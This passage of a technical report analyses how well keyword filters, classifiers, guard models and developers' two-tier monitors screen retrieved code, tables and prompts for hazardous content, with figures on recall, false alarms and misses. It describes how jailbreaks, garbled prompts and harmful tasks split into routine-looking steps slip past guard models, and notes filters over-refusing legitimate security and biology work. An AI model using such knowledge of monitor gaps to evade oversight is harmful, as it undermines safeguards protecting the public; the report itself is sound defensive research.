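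The 30,330 test documents have the same mix. On the benchmark's papers and their rewritten versions, the word list had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. Adding the web documents left recall almost unchanged at 98.21% and lowered precision to 44.02%. But the test included only web documents that the word list had already escalated, so it could not include a hazardous web page that the list had missed. The 98% recall is therefore good evidence about papers but almost no evidence about other formats.

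The web sample gives a rough idea of how precise the list is outside science. Llama labeled 8,538 of about 75,000 escalated web documents as proxy material. If those labels are right, the list correctly flagged only about one in nine of them.

### What carries over to retrieval

The two-stage design carries over well, since the first check takes little computation and most documents never reach the more demanding second one. Even when the team used both stages throughout, building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

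The error rates a developer can tolerate in training carry over less well to retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, because a model can lose many harmless documents without becoming noticeably worse. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a document with an estimated 2% chance of being proxy material was removed. In the final training stage, this threshold excluded 4.96% of documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. In retrieval, a user would notice each false alarm, because the assistant couldn't open the one file they asked about.

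Filter misses also matter more in retrieval than in training. A few hazardous documents among hundreds of millions may teach a model very little, but a single retrieved document enters the context whole, and the open-book test showed that a model can use it there.

The best evidence that the filter worked is that the trained models scored close to random guessing on WMDP's biology questions. The benchmark's compilers wrote those questions from papers in the proxy set, so they test knowledge of the content of those papers. The scores might have been much the same even if the filter had missed every dangerous spreadsheet on the web.

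### Word lists and the vocabulary of files

Word lists can miss code and tables that should be flagged. The lettuce workbook in the previous section contained only one listed term, even with its header, so it passed. Code has a similar problem because programmers abbreviate and join words. A plain text search for "dry weight" would not find a variable called `dry_weight` unless the filter first split such names into separate words.

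Long files cause the opposite error. The filter requires two terms whether a document has 500 words or 50,000, so a longer file has more chances to include them accidentally. Suppose that harmless text contains listed terms at random, on average once every 5,000 words. If *m* is the expected number in a document, the chance of at least two is approximately

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*)

The chance is about 0.5% for a 500-word abstract (*m* = 0.1) and about 91% for a 20,000-word file (*m* = 4). Real terms cluster by subject, so these figures only illustrate the strong effect of length.

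The 40% rule measures how specific a term is to proxy papers compared with general biology papers, so it doesn't show how specific the term is in other kinds of file. The published sample of the list includes "interferon response", "complement activation" and "neutrophil degranulation", which are also names of ordinary biological processes. A routine table of gene activity may list hundreds of such names, so it would probably be escalated. This is an inference from how the list works, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test it.

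### Unfamiliar text

Before a classifier processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, breaking unfamiliar strings into many short fragments. `rh_offset_calib` might become six or seven pieces in an order that never occurs in a sentence. A classifier trained almost entirely on prose has little basis for scoring such a sequence, so the score could be too high or too low.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* scored some harmless translation exercises too high and removed them from an instruction-following dataset. One was about drought monitoring, in English and French. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such false alarms arose because the classifier was trained only on English.

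Unfamiliar text can also cause misses. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested ready-made guard models on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to take control of a model. It reports F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R* and is low if either is low. One model scored 0.721 on jailbreaks like those in its training data and 0.004 on jailbreaks from a different source. On deliberately garbled prompts, a guard model scored 0.085, which the paper attributes to a tokeniser trained on clean English. Source code isn't garbled English, and many tokenisers are trained partly on code, so the effect on ordinary programs is probably smaller, but these studies didn't measure it.

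### Long files and missing context

ModernBERT's 8,192-token limit is high enough to fit code like the 414-line weather script, which a 512-token filter would cut into nine pieces, in a single chunk. The classifier would then see the opening comment together with the formula. But an average supplementary table, at about 71,000 tokens, would still fill nine chunks, and only the first would have the column names.

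Other guard models have much shorter input limits. *AprielGuard* (2025) compared its own model with several others, including Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. To fit long inputs into the Meta classifier, the testers cut them into overlapping segments and used the highest score, much as O'Brien and colleagues do, so false alarms would again become more likely as inputs get longer.

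Increasing the limit would help with a program in one file but not with the lettuce workbook, whose caption is in a different document.

### Labels that describe subjects

The labels may be the hardest problem, because they record what a document is about. WMDP's compilers labelled a paper as proxy material because of its subject, so the classifier learned to recognise subjects. But a file's hazard depends on how much work it would save someone, and a document can match the subject without saving any. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filter had removed a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, neither of which would help anyone do anything dangerous.

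Filters trained on prose are likely to miss hazardous code and tables, whose usefulness often lies in a formula or a column of values rather than in the surrounding words. If lettuce were the dangerous subject, a magazine article about indoor farming would match the filter's labels better than a workbook of lettuce-growing measurements.

Some researchers label text by function instead. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper about marking dangerous training documents rather than deleting them, sorts cybersecurity sentences into practical ones, which describe hands-on attacks, and conceptual or defensive ones. It converts each sentence into an embedding, averages the embeddings in each group, and takes the difference between the two averages. This difference gives a direction along which the method can measure how practical a new text is.

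This is closer to what a hazard filter needs, but the practical group is defined partly by keywords such as "rootkit", "backdoor" and "reverse shell", which also appear in the detection rules defenders write to catch the same tools.

### False alarms on legitimate work

O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They judge most of the removed documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, to be false alarms, and they print two picked at random. In one, a programmer asks how to make compiled software harder to reverse-engineer, and the answer lists commercial products that do this. In the other, a biologist asks what "doublets" are in data from single-cell sequencing, which measures gene activity one cell at a time. Both passed the word-list threshold and then scored above 0.0105 with the classifier.

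Two examples aren't enough to estimate a rate, but coding and biology assistants look up material like this every day. An ordinary script for analysing single-cell data could easily name cell types, reagents and databases in its comments. A filter that judged such scripts by subject would keep blocking them for biologists, and people who never work with biology data wouldn't notice.

Security work has a similar problem because its harmless and harmful material are so alike. In the biology experiment in *Mark, Don't Erase*, general Wikipedia text was enough to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge. For cybersecurity, *Mark, Don't Erase* added 4,173 documents from the field itself, because the model would otherwise tend to refuse too much. A filter trained on exploits as positive examples and general web pages as negative ones would presumably learn to flag anything about security, including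 patches and regression tests.

Developers who screen code for training face this trade-off too. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes filters that use pattern rules to find known exploits and unsafe functions. It recommends that people regularly check a small sample of the filters' decisions, because precision and recall change as the data changes. No widely adopted standard exists for such screening.

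### General guard models on code-related requests

Guard models cover more subjects than a biology filter, and several benchmarks have tested them on material related to code. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models in eight domains. Language models wrote its unsafe requests, statements and conversations to break rules from published safety policies, and also wrote safe counterparts on the same subjects. The "Code" domain covers insecure programming patterns and biased software, and the "Cyber" domain covers malware, phishing and attacks. The table gives F1 and recall, both out of 100, for five of the models.

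| Guard model | Code, F1 | Code, recall | Cyber, F1 | Cyber, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13.8 | 7.5 | 81.6 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 83.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 49.0 | 33.1 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| MDJudge 2 | 56.5 | 45.0 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 64.0 | 50.9 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

All 19 models had a higher F1 on Cyber than on Code. Most of the gap may come from the guard models' policies rather than an inability to read code. Many safety policies have no harm category for insecure programming patterns, and a guard model usually flags only what its categories describe. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports that a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored zero on jailbreaks because none of its 14 categories covers them. The paper calls this a mismatch of categories, not a failure of the model.

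The Cyber results are more encouraging for retrieval, with several general guard models catching around 90% of unsafe requests about attacks. But the intent in these requests and conversations was usually stated in words. The results show that the models can recognize the subject, but an exploit script with no comments would be a harder test.

### Tests on generated code and on agents' tasks

Two studies from 2026 come closer to real files. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) gave language models ordinary programming requests and collected the programs that contained the address of a known scam website. The study was prompted by the case of a user who lost about $2,500 after running a trading script, written by ChatGPT, that sent the key to his cryptocurrency wallet to such a site. The team then ran guard models on the malicious programs, including NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety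 Guard V2, which they connected through NeMo Guardrails and gave an extra category for scam websites.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models recognise harmful tasks for agents. Each of its 2,653 tasks breaks a harmful goal into steps that look routine individually. The guard models read the task descriptions, but not retrieved files or anything an agent did during a task.

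| Study | Text judged | Guard model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Code with a scam address | Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 0–0.7%, depending on which model wrote the code |
| Chen and colleagues | Code with a scam address | OpenAI Moderation | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Code with a scam address | Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.43% |
| Feng and colleagues | All steps of a harmful task | Llama Guard 3 8B | 27.03% |
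| Feng and colleagues | All steps of a harmful task | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, 4B and 8B | 16.59%, 15.30% and 16.21% |

The scam results are weaker evidence against the guard models than they seem. Apart from the address, the programs do what the user asked, and reading the code cannot reveal that a particular website is fraudulent. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address against databases of known scam sites, which would catch what the guard models missed. Because the programs are trojanised code, the experiment also did not test whether guard models recognise exploits.

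Llama Guard 3's 8.43% flag rate on the code alone may not reflect much understanding either. The model also flagged 88 of the 1,377 requests (6.4%), although all of them were written as normal programming questions and only about a quarter named a scam site. When it judged each request together with the resulting code, it flagged 15%, roughly the sum of the two separate rates.

The detection rates in *AgentHazard* were low partly by design. When shown only the first step, no guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks, which may have been correct, since the first step is often harmless. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.11% of the tasks with one step, 11.61% with two and 22.04% with three. This supports checking everything an agent has read so far, although even with all the steps the best model missed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. The reported rates cover only harmful tasks, so they do not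 measure how often the same models would flag harmless ones.

Both studies found misses, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter mostly produced false alarms. Kang and colleagues also found that guard models in their benchmark often erred by missing unsafe content rather than by flagging safe content. A guard model built for chat is therefore likely to let too much code through, and a subject classifier with a very low threshold is likely to block too much.

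None of these tests involved running a filter on a spreadsheet or a source file from a public repository. Such a test may exist, but without one, the claim that prose-trained filters misjudge retrieved files is mostly inferred from how the filters work and from failures on related tasks.

### Whether larger models trained on code would do better

Many of these weaknesses could be specific to small classifiers and older guard models. A language model trained on millions of programs should be able to process `rh_offset_calib` as ordinary input, and it doesn't need a list of words to recognise a memory error. The models that Saebo and colleagues tested turned working PoCs into complete exploits, which is hard to do without understanding the PoC. A guard model with the same ability should be able to judge many exploit scripts correctly.

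The evidence suggests that making a filter larger is not enough on its own. Qwen3Guard detected about the same share of *AgentHazard*'s tasks with 0.6 billion parameters as with 8 billion, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in its training data. Kang and colleagues found that smaller guard models sometimes beat larger ones. GPT-4o, a far larger model than most of the others, caught only a third of the unsafe items in the Code domain. Training on code might help, and these results are a reason to expect more from it than from extra parameters.

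Few studies test that idea directly. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) included two coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3-Coder-Next, on its panel of five judges. Its hypothesis was that they would be better at distinguishing requests for programs from requests for explanations. But like Young and Moody's study, it had no human labels for comparison, so it can't show which judges were more accurate.

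Better models would probably remove the errors caused by vocabulary and unfamiliar text, but they would cost more per file. The errors caused by missing context would remain, because even a large model could not interpret the bare lettuce row, and it would still have to look up the website a trading script contacts. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check the addresses in its code, the share of programs with a scam address fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. The model still often failed to find the warning or to act on it.

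## Classifiers and scanners built for code

Security companies and researchers have built many tools that analyse code, so a developer who wants to screen retrieved scripts may not have to train a new filter. Most of these tools, however, do not assess whether code would help an attacker. Signature scanners recognise previously catalogued malware. Trojan detectors find code that attacks the person who runs it. Insecure-code scanners find programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Only a few classifiers estimate whether a program's function is to harm other people, which is the judgement a retrieval filter has to make.

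The table shows the conclusion each kind of tool should reach about four files. These are predictions based on how the methods work, not test results.

| File | Known malware? | Attacks whoever runs it? | Insecure pattern? | Helps its reader harm others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake exploit that installs a backdoor and contains no working attack | Yes, if someone has catalogued the backdoor | Yes | Possibly | Little, apart from the backdoor itself |
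| A genuine, neatly written level 4 PoC | Only if someone has catalogued it | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The weather script, if it passes whatever the user types straight to the command line | No | No | Yes | No |
| A malware-detection rule | Possibly, because it quotes malware | No | No | Very little |

Three of the four kinds of tool could let the proof-of-concept exploit through while working as designed, even though a hazard filter is mainly meant to catch files like it.

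### Signature scans of code collections

YARA, a widely used signature scanner, searches files for strings, byte sequences and regular expressions, which are patterns that each match many strings. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) ran YARA on repositories of machine-learning models, along with CodeQL, which turns source code into a database and searches it for unsafe programming. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, uses such tools on uploads. According to the study, those checks mainly cover packaged model files, not the rest of a repository's code, so a script that an agent fetches from the site may never have been scanned.

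Developers of code models have also scanned their training data. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an open model trained on The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. A detection tool on Hugging Face marked 654 files there as unsafe, and the team removed them before releasing version 1.2. The paper warns that The Stack may contain malicious code that the tool missed, and that the model might be able to write malware.

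For the next version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the team ran the antivirus program ClamAV with extra signatures from another provider, leaving out those with a high risk of false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000. It covered source code, notebooks, proposed changes to projects and users' problem reports, but not documentation, scientific papers, Wikipedia or posts from question-and-answer sites.

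We can infer little from the low share about how many working exploits stayed in the collection. A signature scan removes copies of catalogued malware, and antivirus companies have presumably had no reason to catalogue most of the short scripts that demonstrate a flaw. The scan would find even less in data tables, because no malware signature would match a row of measurements, whatever its subject. For 8.6% of the notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science site, the team added column names and four sample rows from the table that the notebook loads. A table paired with the notebook that explains it is the kind of training example a filter would need, since the lettuce workbook was unreadable without its caption.

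### Meta's CodeShield

CodeShield checks code written by a language model for insecure patterns. According to Meta's *CodeShield* page, it uses regular expressions and rules for Semgrep, a scanner that matches the structure of code as well as its text. Together they cover more than 50 classes of weakness in eight programming languages, although *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper on the larger system that now includes CodeShield, gives seven. The tool builds on the Insecure Code Detector, which had about 189 patterns in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023).

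CodeShield first runs a light scan that takes about 60 milliseconds, then sends anything suspicious to a fuller analysis that takes about 300. Light scans of 20 retrieved files would take about 1.2 seconds even if they ran one after another. The detector behind CodeShield can also handle incomplete code that a parser would reject, which suits a system that screens code in chunks.

In a test on 50 hand-labelled pieces of model-written code per language, CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. General guard models have done far worse on related material. When Kang and colleagues tested them on requests for insecure code, Llama Guard 4 caught 30.5% and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. The smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 45.8%, but it also flagged 45.5% of the safe requests, so it did little better than chance.

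CodeShield's rules detect careless programming, which is common in harmless code and unnecessary in an attack, so it does not work as a hazard filter. It would probably flag the weather script in the table above and pass the PoC. A developer could instead write Semgrep rules for exploit techniques, but those rules would also flag regression tests and security tools that contain the same techniques.

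### SecurePoC and the 238 rejected flags

SecurePoC is the largest study of public exploit code discussed here. El Yadmani and colleagues searched GitHub three times between April 2022 and August 2024 for repositories that mention the official identifier of a known vulnerability. They found 92,602 repositories, and 20,423 remained after they compared hashes of the contents to remove identical copies.

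GitHub assigns each repository a main programming language where it can. The counts below are for all 92,602.

| Language | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None identified | 66,052 | 71.3% |
| Python | 12,904 | 13.9% |
| C | 3,598 | 3.9% |
| C++ | 1,730 | 1.9% |
| Java | 1,690 | 1.8% |
| Shell | 1,368 | 1.5% |
| All others | 5,260 | 5.7% |

GitHub fails to identify a language when a repository mixes many kinds of file or has only a README describing the attack. The count combines these cases, so it cannot show how much of this material a filter trained on prose could screen.

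The repositories with code are often small. Those in which the tool found something suspicious had a median of 414 lines of analysable text, the same length as the weather script that a 512-token filter would cut into nine pieces. A quarter had 107 lines or fewer, a quarter had more than about 2,300, and the largest had 28.8 million. At 10 tokens per line, at least half would fit whole into a classifier that reads 8,192 tokens. In a random sample of 367, the median repository took up about 400 kilobytes, far more than 414 lines of text would need, so compiled programs, images and similar files presumably make up much of the volume.

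SecurePoC looks for signs that a PoC attacks its user. It uses regular expressions to find IP addresses, URLs and encoded strings, and recognises compiled programs by their file type. It treats an address fixed in the code as suspicious because whoever writes an honest PoC cannot know which machine a tester will target. SecurePoC sends compiled programs and addresses to outside services, chiefly VirusTotal, which collects results from many antivirus scanners. A human analyst then makes the decision.

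The tool processed 19,761 repositories in about six hours but did not complete the other 662 because they were too large or took more than ten minutes. It found at least one indicator in 5,874. An analyst with more than eight years' experience then checked the sample of 367, and 312 of those contained compiled programs or web addresses.

| Item | Found | Flagged by VirusTotal | Upheld by the analyst | Rejected |
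|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | 375 | 172 | 16 | 156 |
| Web addresses | 1,680 | 109 | 27 | 82 |
| Total | 2,055 | 281 | 43 | 238 |

The analyst rejected 238 of the 281 flags, or about 85%. The remaining 43 came from 33 repositories, 10.5% of the 312. El Yadmani and colleagues applied that rate to the 4,839 repositories in the whole collection with compiled programs or web addresses and got 508, or about 2.5% of the 20,423.

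The estimate is rough because it rests on only 33 confirmed cases. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 350 to 700 repositories. El Yadmani and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because it excludes encoded strings and numerical internet addresses, and because the analyst did not inspect anything that VirusTotal had passed. The analyst also checked 100 repositories without indicators and found none that attacked its user, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would add some 400 repositories.

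These results partly support the warning that ordinary malware detection would treat every PoC as malicious. VirusTotal flagged many compiled exploits and well-known hacking tools, which the analyst excluded because they do only what they claim to do. The study did not test the full claim, because SecurePoC never submits source code to VirusTotal.

The 238 rejected flags wrongly marked code as harmful to its user. Some of that code may still help an attacker, but El Yadmani and colleagues had no reason to count those cases. Even so, VirusTotal's flags would make a poor hazard filter, because they would not distinguish an input that only crashes a program from a ready-made attack.

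### Classifiers for malicious function

The existing tools most similar to a retrieval filter classify code by its purpose. Rokon, Islam and Darki (2020), in *SourceFinder*, trained a classifier to recognise repositories that contain malware source code, with 89% precision and 86% recall on labelled data. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024) used ChatGPT to label repositories that present malicious code as educational. A manual check of 100 repositories that ChatGPT had labelled malicious every time found that 85% of the labels were correct, but checking only positive labels cannot measure how many malicious repositories it missed. Both methods classify whole repositories without estimating how much work the code would save an attacker.

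Chen and colleagues found only one open-source safety system for judging malicious code that suited their test. That system, the Llama Nemotron model, missed almost every program with a scam address.

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, compared several classifiers for automatically detecting whether a conversation had produced malicious code. They needed one for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which some teams try to make coding assistants misbehave and others defend them. They had 1,448 labelled conversations, 844 malicious and 594 harmless (the two figures add up to 1,438, so one of the three is slightly wrong). They tested the classifiers on a random 10%, roughly 85 malicious and 60 harmless conversations.

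The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the paper. The false-alarm rate is *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × 844/594, where *R* is recall and *P* is precision.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, given instructions only | 0.988 | 0.625 | 0.765 | about 84% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.835 | about 45% |
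| ModernBERT Base, fine-tuned | 0.965 | 0.661 | 0.825 | 53% to 70% |
| ModernBERT Large, fine-tuned | 0.906 | 0.661 | 0.764 | about 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.810 | about 14% |

ModernBERT Base is given a range because its reported figures are inconsistent. A recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.661 give an F1 of 0.785, but the reported F1 is 0.825. The reported F1 and accuracy both fit a precision of about 0.72, so the 0.661 may have been copied from the figure for ModernBERT Large.

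The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had high recall because it flagged nearly everything. A rule that flags everything would do almost as well on this data, with a recall of 1, a precision of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74. Horal and colleagues used the fine-tuned 8B model in the competition because they needed flags they could trust, and accepted that it missed a quarter of the malicious code.

Llama 3.3 70B over-flagged code but under-flagged prose, which suggests that one threshold would not suit both. On a balanced set of conversations that might contain malicious explanations, its precision was 0.846 and its recall was only 0.669.

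The comparison is too small to show whether CodeBERT's training on code helped. CodeBERT, which was trained on large amounts of source code, had the best F1, but its lead over ModernBERT Base was 0.01. The two models' recall differed by about two of the 85 malicious conversations.

The labels also did not isolate malicious function. Horal and colleagues combined human judgements with automatic code analysis, and the competition counted vulnerable code as well as malicious code, so the classifiers learned a mixture of the two. They also took conversations as input, in which a user's requests may reveal the code's purpose, while a fetched script often has no such clue.

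### What a 5% false-alarm rate means when hazards are rare

More than half of the test conversations were malicious. In retrieval, the proportion will usually be tiny, and precision falls with it. Suppose a filter screens 10,000 chunks, of which 10 are hazardous, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless chunks, or about 500. Only 9 of its roughly 509 flags are right, a precision of 1.8%. In general, for a base rate *b* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

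precision = *Rb* / (*Rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At this base rate, half of the filter's flags would be correct only if it flagged no more than about one in 1,100 harmless chunks. Horal and colleagues' most precise classifier, with a recall of 0.75 and a 14% false-alarm rate, would catch 7 or 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag over 1,400 chunks. Its precision would fall from 88% to about 0.5% because of the lower base rate.

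Real collections of labelled code also tend to be lopsided, if less extremely. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) describes PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, which is a base rate of 3%. The same filter would have a precision of about 35% there. In retrieval, the base rate depends on what the user asks. A search for recipes or tax rules returns almost nothing hazardous, while a search for a known vulnerability might return mostly exploit code. If half the chunks were hazardous, the filter's precision would be 95%. A developer could therefore avoid most false alarms by running the filter only when the request or the search results concern a sensitive subject, but an earlier step would then have to recognise that subject.

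Another remedy is a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second filter has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it keeps about 8 of the 9 hits and 25 of the 500 false alarms, which raises precision to about 24%. Independence is a generous assumption. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works out the equivalent for a model that writes code and a model that reviews it. If *b* is the chance that the writer makes a certain mistake on a given task, and *t* is the chance that the reviewer misses it, the chance that the mistake gets past both is

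E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both models, which Ghanem expects when they share training data. False alarms can overlap in the same way. If the second filter repeated half of the first one's false alarms because both had learned to treat security code as dangerous, about 250 would remain and precision would be only 3%.

Datadog, a software-monitoring company, has reported much lower false-alarm rates for a language model that checks every proposed change to its code for malicious content. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues say that the first prototype wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless changes, and that six months of work cut that to below 0.03%. At the company's volume of almost 10,000 changes a week, this would mean a drop from about 1,000 false alarms a week to about 3.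 The team listed known false alarms in the model's instructions, excluded patterns it knew to be safe, and kept adding labelled examples.

These are the vendor's own figures and should be read with care. The test set contained hundreds of changes, and one false alarm among 900 would be a rate of 0.11%, so the reported 0.03% presumably comes from the months when the model ran on live changes. The team also reports a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless changes passed) of just over 93.5%. If the model passed nearly all harmless changes, its recall was about 87%, so it missed roughly one in eight malicious changes in the test set, though it caught every known attack in a separate collection. The task is also narrower than screening the web, because one company's code has a limited range of styles and the harm being screened for is an attack on the company itself.

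### Why scores fall on fresh code

Published scores for code classifiers can be much too high when the test data resemble the training data. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset, reports that a leading model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68.26% on an older dataset, BigVul, but 3.09% on PrimeVul. If PrimeVul's test portion has the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset, the model did worse than flagging every function as vulnerable, which would score 5.7%.

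PrimeVul removes duplicates so that no function appears in both the training and test sets. It also labels functions more accurately and puts older code in the training set and newer code in the test set. The paper's summary does not separate the effects of these changes. Ghanem attributes the fall to duplicated and mislabelled examples, an explanation that leaves out the split by date.

Duplicate files could make a hazard classifier built from GitHub code look more accurate than it is. Of the 92,602 proof-of-concept repositories that El Yadmani and colleagues found, 78% were exact copies of others. If a developer split such a collection at random into training and test files, most test files would have a copy in the training set, and a classifier could score well just by memorising them. Removing exact copies would still leave near-copies that differ by a comment or a variable name. To remove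 near-copies, The Stack v2's developers compared short runs of words and kept one file from each group of similar files.

Scanners can also do worse on newer code. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested scanners that look for trojanised packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. GuardDog, an existing scanner, caught 94.42% of the malicious packages in the main test set but only 68.12% in a set of newer ones. A classifier for exploit code would probably also catch less over time, since new vulnerabilities call for new techniques.

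PrimeVul also includes a harder test that a hazard benchmark could copy. It pairs 5,480 vulnerable functions with their patched versions, which may differ by only a line or two. A classifier that reacts to subject or style will treat both versions alike. The equivalent for the weather project would be the full script and a copy without the correction formula. If a filter gave both the same score, it would be responding to the file's subject rather than its usefulness. Ghanem also cites work in which small edits that should not have mattered changed GPT-4's answer about whether code was vulnerable in a sixth to a quarter of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and the most recent models may be more consistent.

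### Reading the whole repository

Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, collected the code that accompanied 1,388 papers from four leading security conferences and ran two scanners on it, Semgrep for insecure patterns and Trivy mainly for outdated components with known flaws. The scanners produced 132,431 findings. Rani and Rossow examined five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types. Of these 250 findings, 138 (55.2%) were false positives, 102 were bad practice without a clear route to harm, and only 10 were plausible risks to someone who reused the code.

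They then asked three language models to identify the false positives. In one condition, the model received the finding and the relevant files in a single pass. In the other, it acted as an agent with 20 read-only tools for searching the repository.

| Model | Accuracy, files supplied | Accuracy, exploring | Recall, files supplied | Recall, exploring | Cost per finding, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
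| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5% | 94.4% | 84.8% | 91.9% | $0.229 |
| GPT-5.6 | 76.8% | 88.8% | 94.6% | 77.7% | $0.186 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.4% | 79.5% | $0.026 |

Exploration helped two models considerably and made the third worse. Rani and Rossow found that GLM-5.2 sometimes gave a label that contradicted its own reasoning. GPT-5.6 became more accurate because it raised far fewer false alarms, but it also dismissed more of the real findings. On a harder version of the task, which asked the models to pick out the 10 plausible risks, exploration raised the number GPT-5.6 found from five to nine and the number Claude Sonnet 5 found from three to four. With only 10 cases, these last figures are very weak evidence.

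Reading more of a repository helps only if the model finds the file that matters. In one case, Semgrep had flagged a line in an automated build file that loads an outside component without locking it to a specific version. Given only the supplied evidence, GPT-5.6 rated this a minor weakness. When it could explore the repository, it read more of the build file and the README, found that the same job had written secret signing keys to disk before the component ran, and correctly raised the rating. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 found the one script that made an outdated component dangerous, while GPT-5.6 made more searches but looked in other parts of the project and missed it.

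The experiment concerned whether code would endanger the people who reuse it, so it is indirect evidence for hazard screening. However, a reviewer deciding whether a script would help an attacker needs much of the same information, including which parts run, what input they need and what the other files supply. A filter that read the whole repository could connect the weather script's formula to its constants, or a table with neutral headings to the script that loads it, but it would not have information missing from the repository. PyGuard, the scanner that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* introduces, missed 19 malicious packages, and in all of them the harmful code was outside the package's own Python files, in some cases on another site.

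Cost limits where a developer can use this kind of review. Sending all 509 flagged chunks from the earlier example to an agent at Claude Sonnet 5's rate would cost about $117. An assistant that reads 50 harmless chunks in a session would trigger two or three reviews, adding about 60 cents in total and a delay for each review. Review is most affordable during indexing, because one review can serve every later user until the repository changes.

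## How AI developers' own monitors handle code and data

A company that runs its own model can judge a file by the user's request and the model's answer as well as by the file's contents. A script that no scanner could classify may be easy to classify once the model has explained what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of monitors that use this context in cybersecurity, and Anthropic has done the same for biology. If anything makes up for the weaknesses of filters trained on prose, it is probably these monitors.

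### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model for which it activated its safeguards for "High" cyber capability. They include a two-tier monitor similar to one it had built for biology in ChatGPT Agent. A fast topical classifier passes only the text it classifies as cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model, which places it in OpenAI's taxonomy of low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. The result determines whether the user may see a response, and it can also lead OpenAI to send traffic to a less capable model or look more closely at the account.

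OpenAI tested the two tiers on different material. It tested the classifier on machine-labelled prompts and responses that resembled live traffic, and set the threshold to catch at least 90% of the cyber content. It tested the reasoning model on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Security experts labelled each item in that set by hand.

| Part of the monitor | What it separates | Recall | Precision |
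|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Cybersecurity from everything else | Above 90% | Not given |
| Reasoning model, on users' prompts | High-risk and harmful content from everything else | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning model, on the model's responses | High-risk and harmful content from everything else | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flagged responses were therefore false alarms, and the reasoning model missed about one in nine risky responses. The test set included past misses, which lower recall, and borderline cases, which lower precision. Recall is probably better on ordinary traffic, but precision might not be, because risky content is presumably much rarer there than in a set built to contain it.

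The false-alarm rate is impossible to calculate because OpenAI does not give the share of risky items in this set of hard cases. If one response in ten was risky, a precision of 24.1% means that the model wrongly flagged about 31% of the others. If one in fifty was risky, it wrongly flagged about 6%.

The reasoning model also depends on the classifier, because it reviews only what the classifier flags. If the two made independent mistakes at the reported rates, together they would catch about 80% of risky responses and 70% of risky prompts. Real attacks usually take many messages, so the monitor would have more than one chance to catch them.

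OpenAI also paid testers to look for content that the reasoning model should have blocked under its policy. In 2,151 hours they submitted 279 reports, and expert labellers confirmed 132 of them as misses, or about one for every 16 hours of testing. This rate doesn't show how often the monitor fails in normal use, because the testers were searching for failures. The tests used earlier models and an earlier version of the policy, and OpenAI intended to use the confirmed misses to improve the monitor.

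### Whether the monitor reads the retrieved file

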